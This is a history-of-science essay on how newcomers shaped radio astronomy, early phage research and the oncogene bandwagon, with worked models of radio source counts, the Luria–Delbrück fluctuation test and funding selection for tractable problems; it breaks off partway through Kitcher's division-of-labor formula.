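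The timing of the fringes gives the source's position, and their depth gives its size. A wide source behaves like many small ones side by side. The fringes from some are at a peak while those from others are at a trough, so the combined fringes fade.

In July 1946 Ryle and Derek Vonberg used an instrument of this kind to show that intense radio waves were coming from an area of the Sun about as large as a giant sunspot visible at the time. They realised only later that they had built the radio version of an interferometer that Albert Michelson had designed for light. Lindsay McCready, Pawsey and Ruby Payne-Scott had meanwhile done something similar in Sydney with one antenna on a sea cliff. Waves reached it both directly and by reflection from the water, so the sea took the place of a second antenna.

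Aperture synthesis extends the method from measuring sizes and positions to making pictures. Any picture can be made by adding patterns of stripes, some broad and some fine, running in different directions. A pair of antennas measures the strength and position of one such pattern, and the farther apart the antennas are, the finer the stripes they measure. Radio astronomers record the fringes, move an antenna, and record again until they have covered the separations and directions that would fit inside one enormous dish. They then add up the stripes on a computer. If the sky has not changed in the meantime, the picture is about as sharp as one from the enormous dish would be.

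The Earth's rotation can provide much of the movement the antennas need. Seen from above the North Pole, two antennas on an east–west line turn around each other once a day, and in half a turn the line between them covers every direction. Ryle and Ann Neville demonstrated this in the early 1960s with a map of the sky around the pole that showed details 4.5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) across. Antony Hewish, who shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics with Ryle, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that even the biggest dish anyone could then imagine would not have been sharp enough to show what radio galaxies looked like.

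Ryle's technique drew on more than radar experience. Kellermann traces it to the Sydney cliff-top paper, which set out the Fourier relation between fringes and images, and to Cambridge crystallographers, who used similar mathematics to work out crystal structures. Chris Christiansen, an engineer at Sydney, had already used the Earth's rotation to make an image of the Sun, and the Sydney and Cambridge groups never settled who deserved the credit.

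### Questions that suited the equipment

At first the groups mostly studied whatever their equipment could detect. The Sun was a strong radio source and easy to find, so Sydney and Cambridge began there. Lovell had gone to Jodrell Bank to look for radar echoes from showers of cosmic-ray particles, but found echoes from meteors instead. His calculation of the expected echoes had ignored a damping effect that made them about a million times weaker. Lovell told the 1983 workshop that if he had done the sum correctly, Jodrell Bank would never have started. To try to recover the lost sensitivity, his group spent £1,000 on a wire dish 218 feet (66 metres) across. The dish detected no cosmic-ray showers, but in 1950 two of his colleagues used it to map radio waves from the Andromeda galaxy.

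Ryle's choice of receiver had a more lasting effect. He invented a version of the interferometer that rapidly switched between adding and subtracting the signals from its two antennas. Radiation from broad areas of sky dropped out of the difference, leaving only compact sources. This suited surveys of what people then called radio stars. Nobody knew what these objects were, so counting them was one of the few ways to use the list. Sullivan writes that it is often impossible to say whether instruments or scientific goals came first in these years, and that astronomical questions became the main concern only gradually.

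The main exception came from astronomers. In 1944, in the occupied Netherlands, Jan Oort asked his student Hendrik van de Hulst whether any atom or molecule would emit radio waves at one definite wavelength, since that would reveal how gas moves in the Galaxy. Van de Hulst predicted that hydrogen would emit at 21 centimetres, so those who looked for the signal knew beforehand what a successful result would look like. Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell detected it at Harvard in March 1951, a Dutch team soon followed, and a Sydney team confirmed it. Sullivan finds more cooperation in this work than in the rest of radio astronomy, and closer ties with optical astronomers.

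Researchers counting compact sources had no such test. By 1953 Cambridge had published a list of 50 sources, Mills one of 77 and Jodrell Bank one of 23. The Jodrell Bank researchers found no agreement among the lists where the lists covered the same sky. Researchers argued over what the sources were, and Sullivan attributes these arguments to differences in the groups' techniques, styles and samples of the sky. The early students of electricity whom Kuhn describes had likewise built different theories on different phenomena.

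### Counting radio sources

The worst dispute was about the history of the universe. According to the steady-state theory, which Fred Hoyle and others promoted, the universe looks the same at all times, with new matter forming as it expands. Radio waves from distant sources left them long ago, so a survey of faint sources is partly a survey of the past. If sources used to be more common or more powerful, the steady-state theory is wrong.

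To look for such a change, astronomers need to know what they would see without one. Suppose that sources are spread evenly through flat, unchanging space, with n of them per unit of volume, and that each emits the same power L. The power from a source at distance r spreads over a sphere of area 4πr², so the flux S that reaches a telescope, meaning the power per unit of area, is

S = L / (4πr²)

Every source closer than r looks brighter than S. Rearranging the equation gives r = (L / 4πS)^(1/2). The number of sources brighter than S is n times the volume of a sphere with that radius:

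N(>S) = (4/3)πr³n = (4πn/3) × (L/4π)^(3/2) × S^(−3/2)

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so the count is proportional to S^(−3/2). A survey that detects sources four times fainter reaches twice as far, so it covers eight times the volume and finds eight times as many sources. Real sources differ in power, but the rule holds for each level of power separately, so it holds for the total as long as the mixture is the same everywhere. A graph of log N against log S is then a straight line with a slope of −1.5. A steeper line means extra faint sources. The expansion of the universe also weakens the waves from distant sources, so a steady-state universe should contain slightly fewer faint sources than the rule predicts.

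Ryle's group completed its second survey, 2C, in 1954. The survey listed about 2,000 sources, and their number rose far more steeply toward faint fluxes than the rule allowed. In a 1955 lecture at Oxford, which Longair quotes in *Tuning in to the cosmos*, Ryle said that if most of the sources lay outside the Galaxy, there seemed to be no way to reconcile the counts with a steady-state theory.

The survey had a flaw that radio astronomers call confusion. The telescope could not separate sources that were close together in the sky, so it recorded them as one. Suppose a survey lists everything above 10 units of flux. Two neighbouring sources of 6 units each can appear as a single source of 12. Blending can also hide a source, because the fringes of two neighbours may partly cancel. But faint sources greatly outnumber bright ones, so blending adds more entries than it removes. If 100 real sources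 lie above the limit and 300 lie just below it, and blending moves a tenth of each group across, the list gains 30 false entries, loses 10 true ones and ends up with 120. Bright sources are few and blending changes their measured flux relatively little, so the surplus is mostly at the faint end, where it looks like evidence of a changing universe.

Mills exposed the error in Sydney with a different kind of instrument, the Mills Cross. It consisted of two long rows of antennas at right angles, and by combining their signals he could pick out the small patch of sky where the two rows' fields of view crossed. His survey failed to confirm most of the Cambridge sources in the area of sky it shared with 2C. The slope of the Sydney counts was −1.65, which Mills and Bruce Slee considered too close to −1.5 to matter. In 1957 they blamed the discrepancy mainly on errors in the Cambridge catalogue and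 said their own counts showed no clear cosmological effect.

Peter Scheuer, a member of Ryle's own group, found a way to get useful information from the bad survey. He worked out statistically what mixture of strong and weak sources would make the recorded signal vary as much as it did, without trying to pick out individual sources. He got a slope of −1.8, which means that a survey reaching four times fainter finds about 12 times as many sources, compared with about 10 for the Sydney slope and 8 for evenly spread sources.

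Later surveys matched Scheuer's result. Cambridge doubled the frequency for its third survey, which doubled the telescope's resolution and reduced confusion, and then built a new instrument for the fourth. The 4C catalogue, which Ryle's group finished publishing in 1965, contained almost 5,000 sources and gave a slope of −1.8. A much deeper survey in 1968 showed the counts levelling off at very faint fluxes. Its results implied that the most powerful sources had been most common when the universe was much younger.

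Ryle was right that the universe had changed, but most of his 1955 evidence was spurious. Kellermann considers modern counts much closer to Sydney's than to 2C's, and says Sydney had much better data but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the Big Bang, was discovered in 1965 and gave separate, stronger evidence against a steady state. In 1955 radio astronomers had no agreed rule for how many sources a telescope of a given resolution could list before blends spoiled the count. They worked one out by arguing over the flawed 2C catalogue.

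### Joining the optical astronomers

Astronomers could learn much more about a radio source once they found it in a photograph. Even a small patch of sky contains many stars and galaxies, so a match requires an accurate position. The positions in Cambridge's first survey were too rough. In 1951 Graham Smith, a member of Ryle's group, used two of the German dishes to locate the four brightest northern sources to within about one arcminute. Walter Baade and Rudolph Minkowski, who had access to the large Californian telescopes, then searched those positions. They matched Cassiopeia A to the debris of an exploded star in our Galaxy, and Cygnus A to a faint and very distant galaxy.

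The result changed Ryle's mind. He had thought that most radio sources were an unknown kind of dim star scattered through our Galaxy. Now he reasoned that if the second brightest source in the northern sky was so far away, many fainter ones must be further still, and that counting them could reveal the history of the universe.

Baade and Minkowski thanked the groups in Sydney, Cambridge and Manchester for sharing results before publication. Sullivan describes most traditional astronomers as neutral towards the newcomers, some as supportive, and some as patronising or dismissive. Kellermann remembers Greenstein calling radio astronomers "wirewelders" at Caltech. But radio and traditional astronomers accepted the same evidence. According to Sullivan, finding an optical counterpart made a radio source more real than a trace on a paper chart did. It also let astronomers use their existing methods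 for measuring distance and composition. In the early 1960s, a position for the source 3C 273 led Maarten Schmidt to recognise the first quasar, an object that looks like a star but shines about 1,000 times as brightly as a galaxy.

The radar engineers entered an unsettled subject on the edge of astronomy, a mature science, and borrowed many of astronomy's standards. Sullivan concludes that radio astronomy became a branch of astronomy rather than a separate discipline, and that it was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

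### Why the United States fell behind

The American case suggests that skilled engineers and money were not enough to lead in radio astronomy. The United States had Jansky, Reber, an enormous wartime radar programme and the world's best optical telescopes, and its military funded radio research generously after the war, but Sullivan finds that the British and Australian groups accomplished far more. The American military wanted equipment for shorter wavelengths, where the instruments of the day could detect little from space. Optical astronomy was also strong in the United States, and its astronomers were slow to value radio work, which discouraged newcomers. In Australia, optical astronomy was too weak to have much effect either way. Lovell showed the 1983 workshop a chart by Edge and Mulkay in which radio's share of the main American astronomical journal lagged about four years behind its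 share of the British one.

By 1954 American astronomers were worried about competition from the British and Australians. Greenstein and others asked the National Science Foundation for $250,000 a year, partly to support five universities that would train graduate students to compete with them. Money for telescopes soon followed, but there were too few people to use them. Edge and Mulkay estimated that, around 1960, the United States had at least as many radio astronomers from Sydney or Jodrell Bank as American-born ones. Bolton and his colleague Gordon Stanley had moved from Sydney to Caltech in 1955 to set up its radio observatory. Physics World's *Radio astronomy from amateur roots to worldwide groups* describes the early field as an uneasy marriage between astronomy and electrical engineering, which eased as universities began to train students as radio astronomers from the start.

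### What made the influx widen the field

The radar researchers greatly outnumbered the handful of people who had studied cosmic radio waves before the war, but they were few compared with astronomers as a whole. Sullivan puts radio work at 3–6% of astronomy in 1953. Optical astronomers kept their telescopes and research problems, and gained strange new objects to photograph. British research funding also grew by about 5% a year in real terms between 1956 and 1970, according to Longair, so Britain could build new radio telescopes without cutting funds for older subjects.

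The radar engineers probably succeeded mainly because radio waves opened a part of nature nobody had examined. Almost any competent survey was going to find something. Radio astronomy is therefore an easy test of what engineers can do for a young field, because they could succeed without first choosing a good question. They also had surplus equipment, though it would have been of little use without people who knew how to rebuild it.

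Having several independent groups mattered most when somebody made a mistake. Sydney and Cambridge were rivals with different employers, instruments and views of the sky, so Mills had the means and the motive to check Ryle's catalogue. A group could also correct itself, as Scheuer's work shows, but he was reanalysing a survey that outsiders were already criticising. The groups also corrected a shared error. Hey had taken the flickering of Cygnus A as evidence that the source itself was varying. After some argument, researchers agreed by 1951 that the Earth's upper atmosphere caused the flicker, much as moving air makes stars twinkle.

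This variety became harder to afford as telescopes grew. Cambridge's first survey instrument had cost £350, but its new observatory in 1957 needed £100,000 from an electronics company as well as public money. The Sydney group concentrated on a single 64-metre dish at Parkes, which opened in 1961, and closed most of its field stations. Mills and Christiansen, who had built some of the group's most original instruments, left for the University of Sydney and built new ones there.

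## Shared training and materials among physicists in early molecular biology

Radio astronomers caught mistakes partly because Sydney and Cambridge used different instruments. In the 1940s, researchers who studied viruses of bacteria instead agreed to work on the same few viruses and taught newcomers the same experiments, so that laboratories could compare their measurements. Some of the newcomers were physicists, and historians still argue about how much they contributed to molecular biology, which explains life through the structure and behaviour of its molecules.

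### The phage group

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. One particle enters a cell, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases some 200 copies. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist from Berlin, hoped to learn from this simple system what a gene is and how it copies itself. In 1940 he took a junior physics post at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology.

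At the end of that year Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who had qualified as a doctor, specialised in radiology and dabbled in physics in Rome. Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* describes Luria as bored with medicine and Delbrück as bored with physics. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Luria later said that probably nobody else at the time was studying phage with the questions of molecular biology in mind. Alfred Hershey, who joined them in 1943, was a microbiologist in St Louis, so Delbrück was the only one of the three founders who was a physicist by profession.

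The physicists were entering an unsettled subject. Lederberg (1995) recalls in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli* that the genetics of microorganisms was almost unknown before the war. Eight people attended the first meeting of phage researchers, which Delbrück held in 1947.

### The agreement and the course

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, one might have made a mistake, or their viruses might have been different. Delbrück therefore negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

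In 1945 he also started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island. The annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) explains that very few people knew the techniques well. For three weeks, students did experiments on three days a week and discussed the results on another three. Applicants had to know some calculus, understand exponential functions, and be able to multiply and divide large numbers. The laboratory planned to test them on all three.

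Students needed the arithmetic because phages are too small to see through a light microscope. They diluted a sample and spread it over a plate of bacteria. Each phage killed the bacteria around it and left a clear spot, called a plaque, that they could count by eye. If a tenth of a millilitre of a sample diluted ten million times produces 50 plaques, the original sample contained 50 × 10 × 10,000,000, or five billion, phages per millilitre. In later sessions, students measured how long an infected cell takes to burst and how many phages it releases.

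The first class had six students: two from a chemistry department, two biochemists, a professor of bacteriology and an Icelandic physicist. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1946) lists twelve students for the second year, mostly biochemists, bacteriologists and geneticists. These students worked in pairs to save materials, and the staff found that they taught one another a good deal. Physicists were more visible in the third year, when the fifteen students included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Philip Morrison of Cornell's physics department (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). Seymour Benzer, a physicist from Purdue University, and Gunther Stent, a chemist, took the course in 1948. By then 47 people had attended, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) counted 30 of them as active researchers with doctorates.

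The course ran for 26 years and trained more than 400 people. According to the National Academy of Sciences, at least 30 of the about 130 people who took it in the first ten years became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them would probably have entered the field without it.

The treaty standardised the organisms and the course standardised the measurements, but researchers could still choose their own questions. However, using the same few phages limited what they could observe. All of the T phages kill the cells they infect, whereas many other phages can lie dormant in a cell for generations, a condition called lysogeny. Delbrück doubted that lysogeny existed, and he could not have discovered his mistake by studying the T phages. André Lwoff, who had met the phage group in 1946, took up the problem at the Pasteur Institute in Paris around 1949 and soon demonstrated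 that lysogeny was real.

### The fluctuation test

The group's best-known early result concerned how bacteria become resistant to phage. When researchers expose a billion bacteria to a phage, nearly all die, but a few survive and grow into resistant colonies. One explanation was that contact with the phage made a few bacteria resistant, and they passed the resistance to their descendants. The other was that a few had mutated before exposure. Researchers could not look for resistant bacteria beforehand, because the only way to identify them was to add the phage.

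The dispute bore on whether bacteria have genes. Robert Robbins, who introduced a 2001 edition of the paper that resolved the dispute, quotes the biologist Julian Huxley denying that bacteria have genes and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky suggesting that they might be the best material for studying mutation. He also quotes a researcher who complained of "an almost hopeless state of confusion".

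Luria had been trying to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changes as a culture grows, but his counts varied wildly from one culture to the next. In February 1943, at a faculty dance, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realised that mutation should produce similarly uneven results, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves many resistant descendants, while a late one leaves only a few. Luria wrote to Delbrück, who supplied the mathematics two weeks later. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) compared what the two explanations of resistance, mutation and acquired immunity, predict for many separate cultures, each grown from a few bacteria.

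Suppose first that contact with the phage causes resistance. If each of N bacteria has the same tiny chance p of becoming resistant, the average number of resistant bacteria is Np. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is Np(1 − p). Because p is tiny, the variance should almost equal the mean.

Now suppose that resistance comes from earlier mutations. Let a culture double g times and end with N bacteria, each of which has a small chance μ of mutating per generation. With k doublings still to go, there are N/2^k bacteria, so on average μN/2^k of them mutate. Each of these leaves 2^k descendants. Every generation therefore contributes μN resistant bacteria on average, and over g generations

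mean = gμN

The number of mutations in a generation is a count of rare, independent events, so its variance equals its mean, μN/2^k. Multiplying a count by 2^k multiplies its variance by the square of 2^k, so the generation adds μN × 2^k to the variance of the final count. Adding up the generations gives

variance = μN(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(g−1)) = μN(2^g − 1)

The variance is therefore (2^g − 1)/g times the mean, or about 102 times the mean after ten doublings. Luria and Delbrück assumed continuous growth instead of discrete doublings, but their formulas have the same form. They also accounted for very early mutations being too rare to turn up in a small set of cultures, which lowers the variance one should expect to see.

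In one experiment they grew 20 separate cultures and counted the resistant bacteria in a sample of each. The counts were 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0 and 35. The mean was 11.35, and the variance, corrected for sampling, was 694. Three cultures contained about nine tenths of the resistant bacteria. For comparison, they took ten samples from a single culture and found between 13 and 26 resistant bacteria in each, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15.

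The samples from the single culture show that the counting method was sound, but the separate cultures could still have differed in some unnoticed way that affected how bacteria responded to the phage. But in a larger experiment with 87 cultures, the distribution of resistant bacteria among cultures was close to what the mutation theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück's estimates of the mutation rate also stayed within a factor of four across two growth media and culture volumes that differed fifty-fold.

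Luria and Delbrück also used the 87 cultures to estimate the mutation rate. If cultures average m mutations each, the chance that a culture has none is e^(−m). Of the 87 cultures, 29, or a third, had no resistant bacteria, so m was about 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, and after converting to cell divisions, they estimated about one mutation in every 300 million divisions. A second method, based on the average count of resistant bacteria, gave a rate roughly five times higher, because a few cultures with very many resistant bacteria inflate the average.

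Luria and Delbrück claimed proof only for the virus and bacterium they had used. Their choice of strain was lucky, as Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight*. Many bacteria can acquire resistance from contact with a phage through a defence called CRISPR, but it did not operate in this strain. *Microfluidic Ecology Unravels the Genetic and Ecological Drivers of T4r Bacteriophage Resistance* describes a later reanalysis by Holmes and colleagues, which confirmed that the 1943 data rule out purely induced resistance. However, a mixture of induced resistance and earlier mutation fits the data as well as mutation alone. The experiment therefore settled the main point in dispute, which was whether resistance can arise without the phage.

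The fluctuation test shows what physics training could add. Other bacteriologists had treated erratic counts as a nuisance. Mary Bunting, for example, had avoided the problem in studies of coloured bacteria by starting each culture with about 100,000 cells, which evens out the effect of early mutations. Luria and Delbrück calculated how much the counts should vary and used that as the test. The idea came from Luria, a doctor, but a footnote to the paper credits Delbrück, the physicist, with the theory, which few bacteriologists could have supplied.

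### Where physics training did not help

Following the physicist Niels Bohr, Delbrück had hoped that the study of life might run into a paradox like those of atomic physics and require new laws. No such paradox appeared, and the double helix, which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953, suggested how genes could be copied by ordinary chemistry.

The physicist Richard Feynman spent a sabbatical in 1959–60 working on biology at Caltech, where Delbrück now had his laboratory. Feynman found that a second mutation in a phage gene could nearly cancel the effect of the first. According to Seara da Ciência (2019), he suggested that one mutation gave the protein a positive charge and the other a negative charge. His colleagues called the mutations "feyntrons" and persuaded him to publish, and he co-wrote a paper in *Genetics* with four others. More likely, one mutation adds a letter to the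 genetic message and the other removes one, which restores the correct grouping of the letters that follow. In 1961 Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues used pairs of this kind to show that cells read the message three letters at a time. Feynman also worked on ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, and admitted in his memoirs that he had ruined a promising experiment by supplying contaminated ones. He could spot an interesting pattern quickly, but he had little time in one year to learn the chemistry or the bench work.

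The phage group was also slow to take up biochemistry. An article from Caltech describes the group's research there under Delbrück as largely an attempt to apply formal genetics, the study of how traits pass to offspring, to phage reproduction. This approach can show that genes exist and how they are arranged, but not what they are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty of the Rockefeller Institute reported that DNA is the substance that permanently changes one type of pneumonia bacterium into another. The phage group did not reorganise its research around DNA, even though Delbrück knew of the work and two of Avery's colleagues, Rollin Hotchkiss and Harriet Taylor, took the phage course in its first two years.

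Most phage researchers accepted that genes are made of DNA only in 1952, after an experiment by members of their own group. Hershey and Martha Chase labelled phage DNA with radioactive phosphorus and phage protein with radioactive sulphur, let the phages attach to bacteria, and used a kitchen blender to shake off what remained outside the cells. Most of the phosphorus had entered the cells, while most of the sulphur had not. They separated DNA from protein less cleanly than Avery had, but they used an organism and methods that the group trusted. Sharing these made it easy for the group to accept its own members' results, and may have made it easier to disregard results from outside.

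The neglect of biochemistry had more to do with the leaders' priorities than with who attended the classes. Biochemists outnumbered physicists in the first two classes. One of the biochemists, Seymour Cohen, later measured how infected bacteria make DNA, and two other researchers confirmed his results at Cold Spring Harbor in 1947.

### How much credit the physicists deserve

The earliest histories gave physicists a leading part. Donald Fleming, in *Émigré Physicists and the Biological Revolution* (1968), emphasised refugees such as Delbrück and Szilard and the ambition they brought to biology. Stent, who had joined the group through the 1948 course, put it at the centre of molecular biology's "romantic" period. In 1972 the sociologist Nicholas Mullins traced how a few collaborators grew into a recognised speciality. Part of this is well supported. According to the National Academy of Sciences,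 about as many recruits to phage research up to 1953 came from the physical sciences as from the biological ones. But participants wrote much of the early history, including a 1966 volume of recollections that Stent co-edited in Delbrück's honour.

Later historians examined the role of money and status. Lily Kay reports in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the Rockefeller Foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation's policy gave physical scientists and their techniques power over biology's agenda. Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that biologists borrowed the authority of physics as much as its methods.

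The phage group's records support Kay's view that the money was important. The foundation paid for half of Delbrück's time, supported Luria soon after he reached New York, and helped fund the fluctuation test. It also funded two Icelandic students on the early courses. Prestige mattered as well. Watson had studied biology, but he said he joined mainly because of the "legendary figure" of Delbrück in *What Is Life?*, a popular book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger.

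Much of the field developed without physicists, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they founded it. Avery's team worked in medical bacteriology. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg, then a medical student, and the biochemist Edward Tatum discovered that bacteria can exchange genes. Physicists and chemists both contributed to a separate tradition that used X-rays to work out the structures of proteins and DNA. Physicists probably made phage genetics more rigorous and attracted able people to it sooner, but biologists would probably have found out what genes are made of without Delbrück.

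### What the course did for newcomers

A three-week course let people try a new field without giving up much time. Most students went back to other work, and those who stayed usually had much more to learn. Benzer took the course in 1948, then spent several years in other people's laboratories, including Delbrück's and Lwoff's. In 1955 he published a map of mutations within a single phage gene, which showed that a gene is divisible. His career is a useful contrast to Feynman's year, although two people are not a representative sample.

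Phage research still grew quickly. Cobb (2013) reports that 272 scientists attended the 1953 Cold Spring Harbor symposium on viruses, six years after Delbrück's meeting of eight. The symposium had a broader subject, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but even the course's 47 students in four years were many compared with the number of researchers already in the field. Experienced researchers could nevertheless teach each class in person, and only a few students a year became specialists. The case suggests that a young field can absorb many newcomers relative to its size if it trains them in small groups and gives them comparable materials. No large untrained group entered the field, so the case can't show what effect one would have had.

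These entrants were mostly physicists, chemists, doctors and biologists rather than engineers, and many had already completed doctorates. Benzer, who had worked on semiconductors for radar, came fairly close to being an engineer. So did Szilard and his colleague Aaron Novick, who took the course together in 1947 and around 1950 built the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate for as long as an experiment requires. It let them watch resistant mutants accumulate over time, which Luria had been unable to measure reliably. But both already had long research careers or training when they built it, so the phage group is better evidence for proposals to recruit physicists into alignment research than for proposals to recruit programmers.

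## How newcomers choose problems they can finish

Newcomers to phage research could begin with a three-week course and viruses that other laboratories also used. By the early 1980s, cancer researchers could order much of what they needed for a new line of work by post, including printed recipes, purified enzymes and copied genes, and hundreds of projects were soon using the same approach. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) explains why so many people chose the same problems at once. She interviewed researchers and administrators and observed cancer laboratories until 1986.

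### What makes a problem do-able

In work published in 1987, Fujimura developed the idea of a "do-able" problem, one where the experiment, the laboratory and outside demand fit together. Scientists must be able to carry out the experiment. Their laboratory must already have the staff, skills and equipment for it, or be able to get them fairly cheaply. And somebody outside the laboratory must want the result enough to fund it, publish it or use it.

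Before the mid-1970s, many funders would have welcomed a study of the genes behind human cancer, but biologists had no way to manipulate the DNA of complex cells. Researchers who studied tumour viruses had experiments that worked in laboratory animals, but critics complained that this work had done little for human patients.

Better tools can make a problem do-able even when the question stays the same. Biologists once needed the manual skill Fujimura calls "golden hands" to separate pieces of DNA by size in a centrifuge, so few of them tried. Once companies sold equipment that separated the pieces with an electric field, experiments that depended on this step flourished. How long a problem takes also matters. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

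### The oncogene bandwagon

Cancer research in the 1960s included specialists in hormones, immunity, inheritance, radiation, viruses and drugs, each with their own methods. None had a reliable treatment for most solid tumours. In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a more complex organism. By 1977 they could copy a chosen piece of DNA by growing it inside bacteria, and could read its sequence faster. Biologists call these methods recombinant DNA techniques.

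At first only specialists could use the methods of molecular biology, but that changed quickly. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, gave a gene to a student who had never done any sequencing, and in seven months the student had sequenced about 1,000 letters of it. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of step-by-step instructions. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and by 1986 machines could do sequencing that had once been enough for a thesis.

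Researchers also needed a reason to use these tools on cancer, and the oncogene theory gave them one. It held that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. Tumour virologists and molecular biologists had found such genes by different routes, and by 1983 they were arguing that these were the same kind of gene. They presented the theory as a single explanation for cancers that other researchers had traced to chemicals, radiation, hormones or viruses. A newcomer who had learned the techniques for manipulating genes could use the theory to choose a gene and interpret the result.

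The theory's supporters made it easy to join them. They wrote review articles full of questions that other laboratories could start on with skills they already had, and in 1984 they began holding annual meetings. They also gave away probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory received so many requests that a technician worked full-time sending out probes, until the laboratory handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

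People joined oncogene research for different reasons. Tumour virologists were losing support because the National Cancer Institute had broken up its heavily criticised virus programme in 1980. The institute's director could now tell Congress that the nearly $1 billion spent on the programme had led to the discovery of oncogenes. Molecular biologists gained entry to a rich field. Students got short projects and learned skills that employers wanted. One switched from immunology after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

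The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The category was new in 1983, so some of the increase may be relabelled work. But NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, which it had tracked for longer, also rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

### What the bandwagon displaced and achieved

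Some of the money for oncogene research came from older lines of work. The National Cancer Institute's director said in 1983 that the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years. He thought some of this research was no longer necessary, but he also expected the budget to grow little, if at all, so oncogene research could expand only if other work shrank. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, replaced its leaders with molecular biologists and moved away from immunology.

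The narrowing was far from complete. In 1984 the institute spent $198 million of its $1.2 billion budget, or about a sixth, on molecular genetics. Clinical, epidemiological and other basic research continued.

Fujimura set out to explain why people accepted the theory, not to judge whether it was right, and she wrote too early to assess its results. The theory has held up well. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won the 1989 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that cancer genes in viruses come from normal cells. US regulators approved trastuzumab, which targets the protein made by one oncogene, in 1998, and imatinib, which blocks the protein made by another, in 2001. Some supporters had also hoped for a common cure for all cancers, but none followed.

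Immunology, which Sloan-Kettering had downgraded, later produced some of the most important new cancer treatments, drugs that stop tumours from holding back the immune system. US regulators approved the first in 2011. Nobody can say whether more money for immunology in the 1980s would have brought them sooner. The oncogene bandwagon may have been a good investment and also have delayed these drugs.

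### How funding selects for tractable problems

A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that new academics needed data quickly to win grants, so they avoided fundamental problems and added a little to a "well-plowed field". Funders can produce the same pattern even if newcomers don't prefer easy problems.

Suppose 100 people enter a field. Fifty choose tractable problems, which give them an 80% chance of a result in each funding cycle, and fifty choose hard problems, which give them a 10% chance. Funders renew only those who get results. The table gives the average outcome for 100 newcomers and for 200.

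| | On tractable problems | On hard problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 newcomers at the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one cycle | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| After two cycles | 32 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 200 newcomers at the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one cycle | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| After two cycles | 64 | 1 | 1.5% |

The funding rule causes all the narrowing here. Doubling the intake doubles every count but doesn't change the shares. It even raises the probability that at least one person is still working on hard problems after two cycles, from about 40% to 63%. The rule also reduces the number of hard results. Funders can expect 5.5 over the two cycles, compared with 10 if they had kept all fifty people on.

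A surge narrows the field further if the new entrants are less likely to choose hard problems. If only 10 of the second hundred choose them, the share working on hard problems is 30% instead of 50% at the start, and 0.7% instead of 1.5% after two cycles.

A fixed budget can do more damage. Suppose a funder can afford 60 renewals. With 100 newcomers, 45 have results after one cycle, so the funder can give the other 15 places to people who need more time on hard problems, which keeps 20 people on hard problems in total. With 200 newcomers, 90 have results and compete for the same 60 places. If the funder picks among them at random, only about 7 of the 60 will be working on hard problems. The number of people working on hard problems therefore falls from 20 to about 7, even though twice as many tried them.

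Attention can also steer the next newcomers toward tractable problems. After one cycle, 40 of the 45 successes are on tractable problems. If the next group chooses problems in proportion to the successes it sees, 89% will start on tractable ones.

These pressures can be weaker in practice. Funders can judge how well somebody tackled a hard problem, not only whether they solved it. Researchers can divide a hard problem into parts or work on an easier one alongside it.

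### Whether ambition spreads researchers out

People who want to be first have a reason to avoid crowds. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models and guess, and they all agree that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they will all use X-rays, and nobody will find the structure if X-rays fail.

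Suppose that n people give a method this chance of success:

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the chemists' overall chance is the sum of the chances for the two methods. With N chemists, the sum is largest when one more person would add the same amount to either method. If p₁ is the value of p for X-rays and p₂ its value for models, the best number of people to put on X-rays is

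n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

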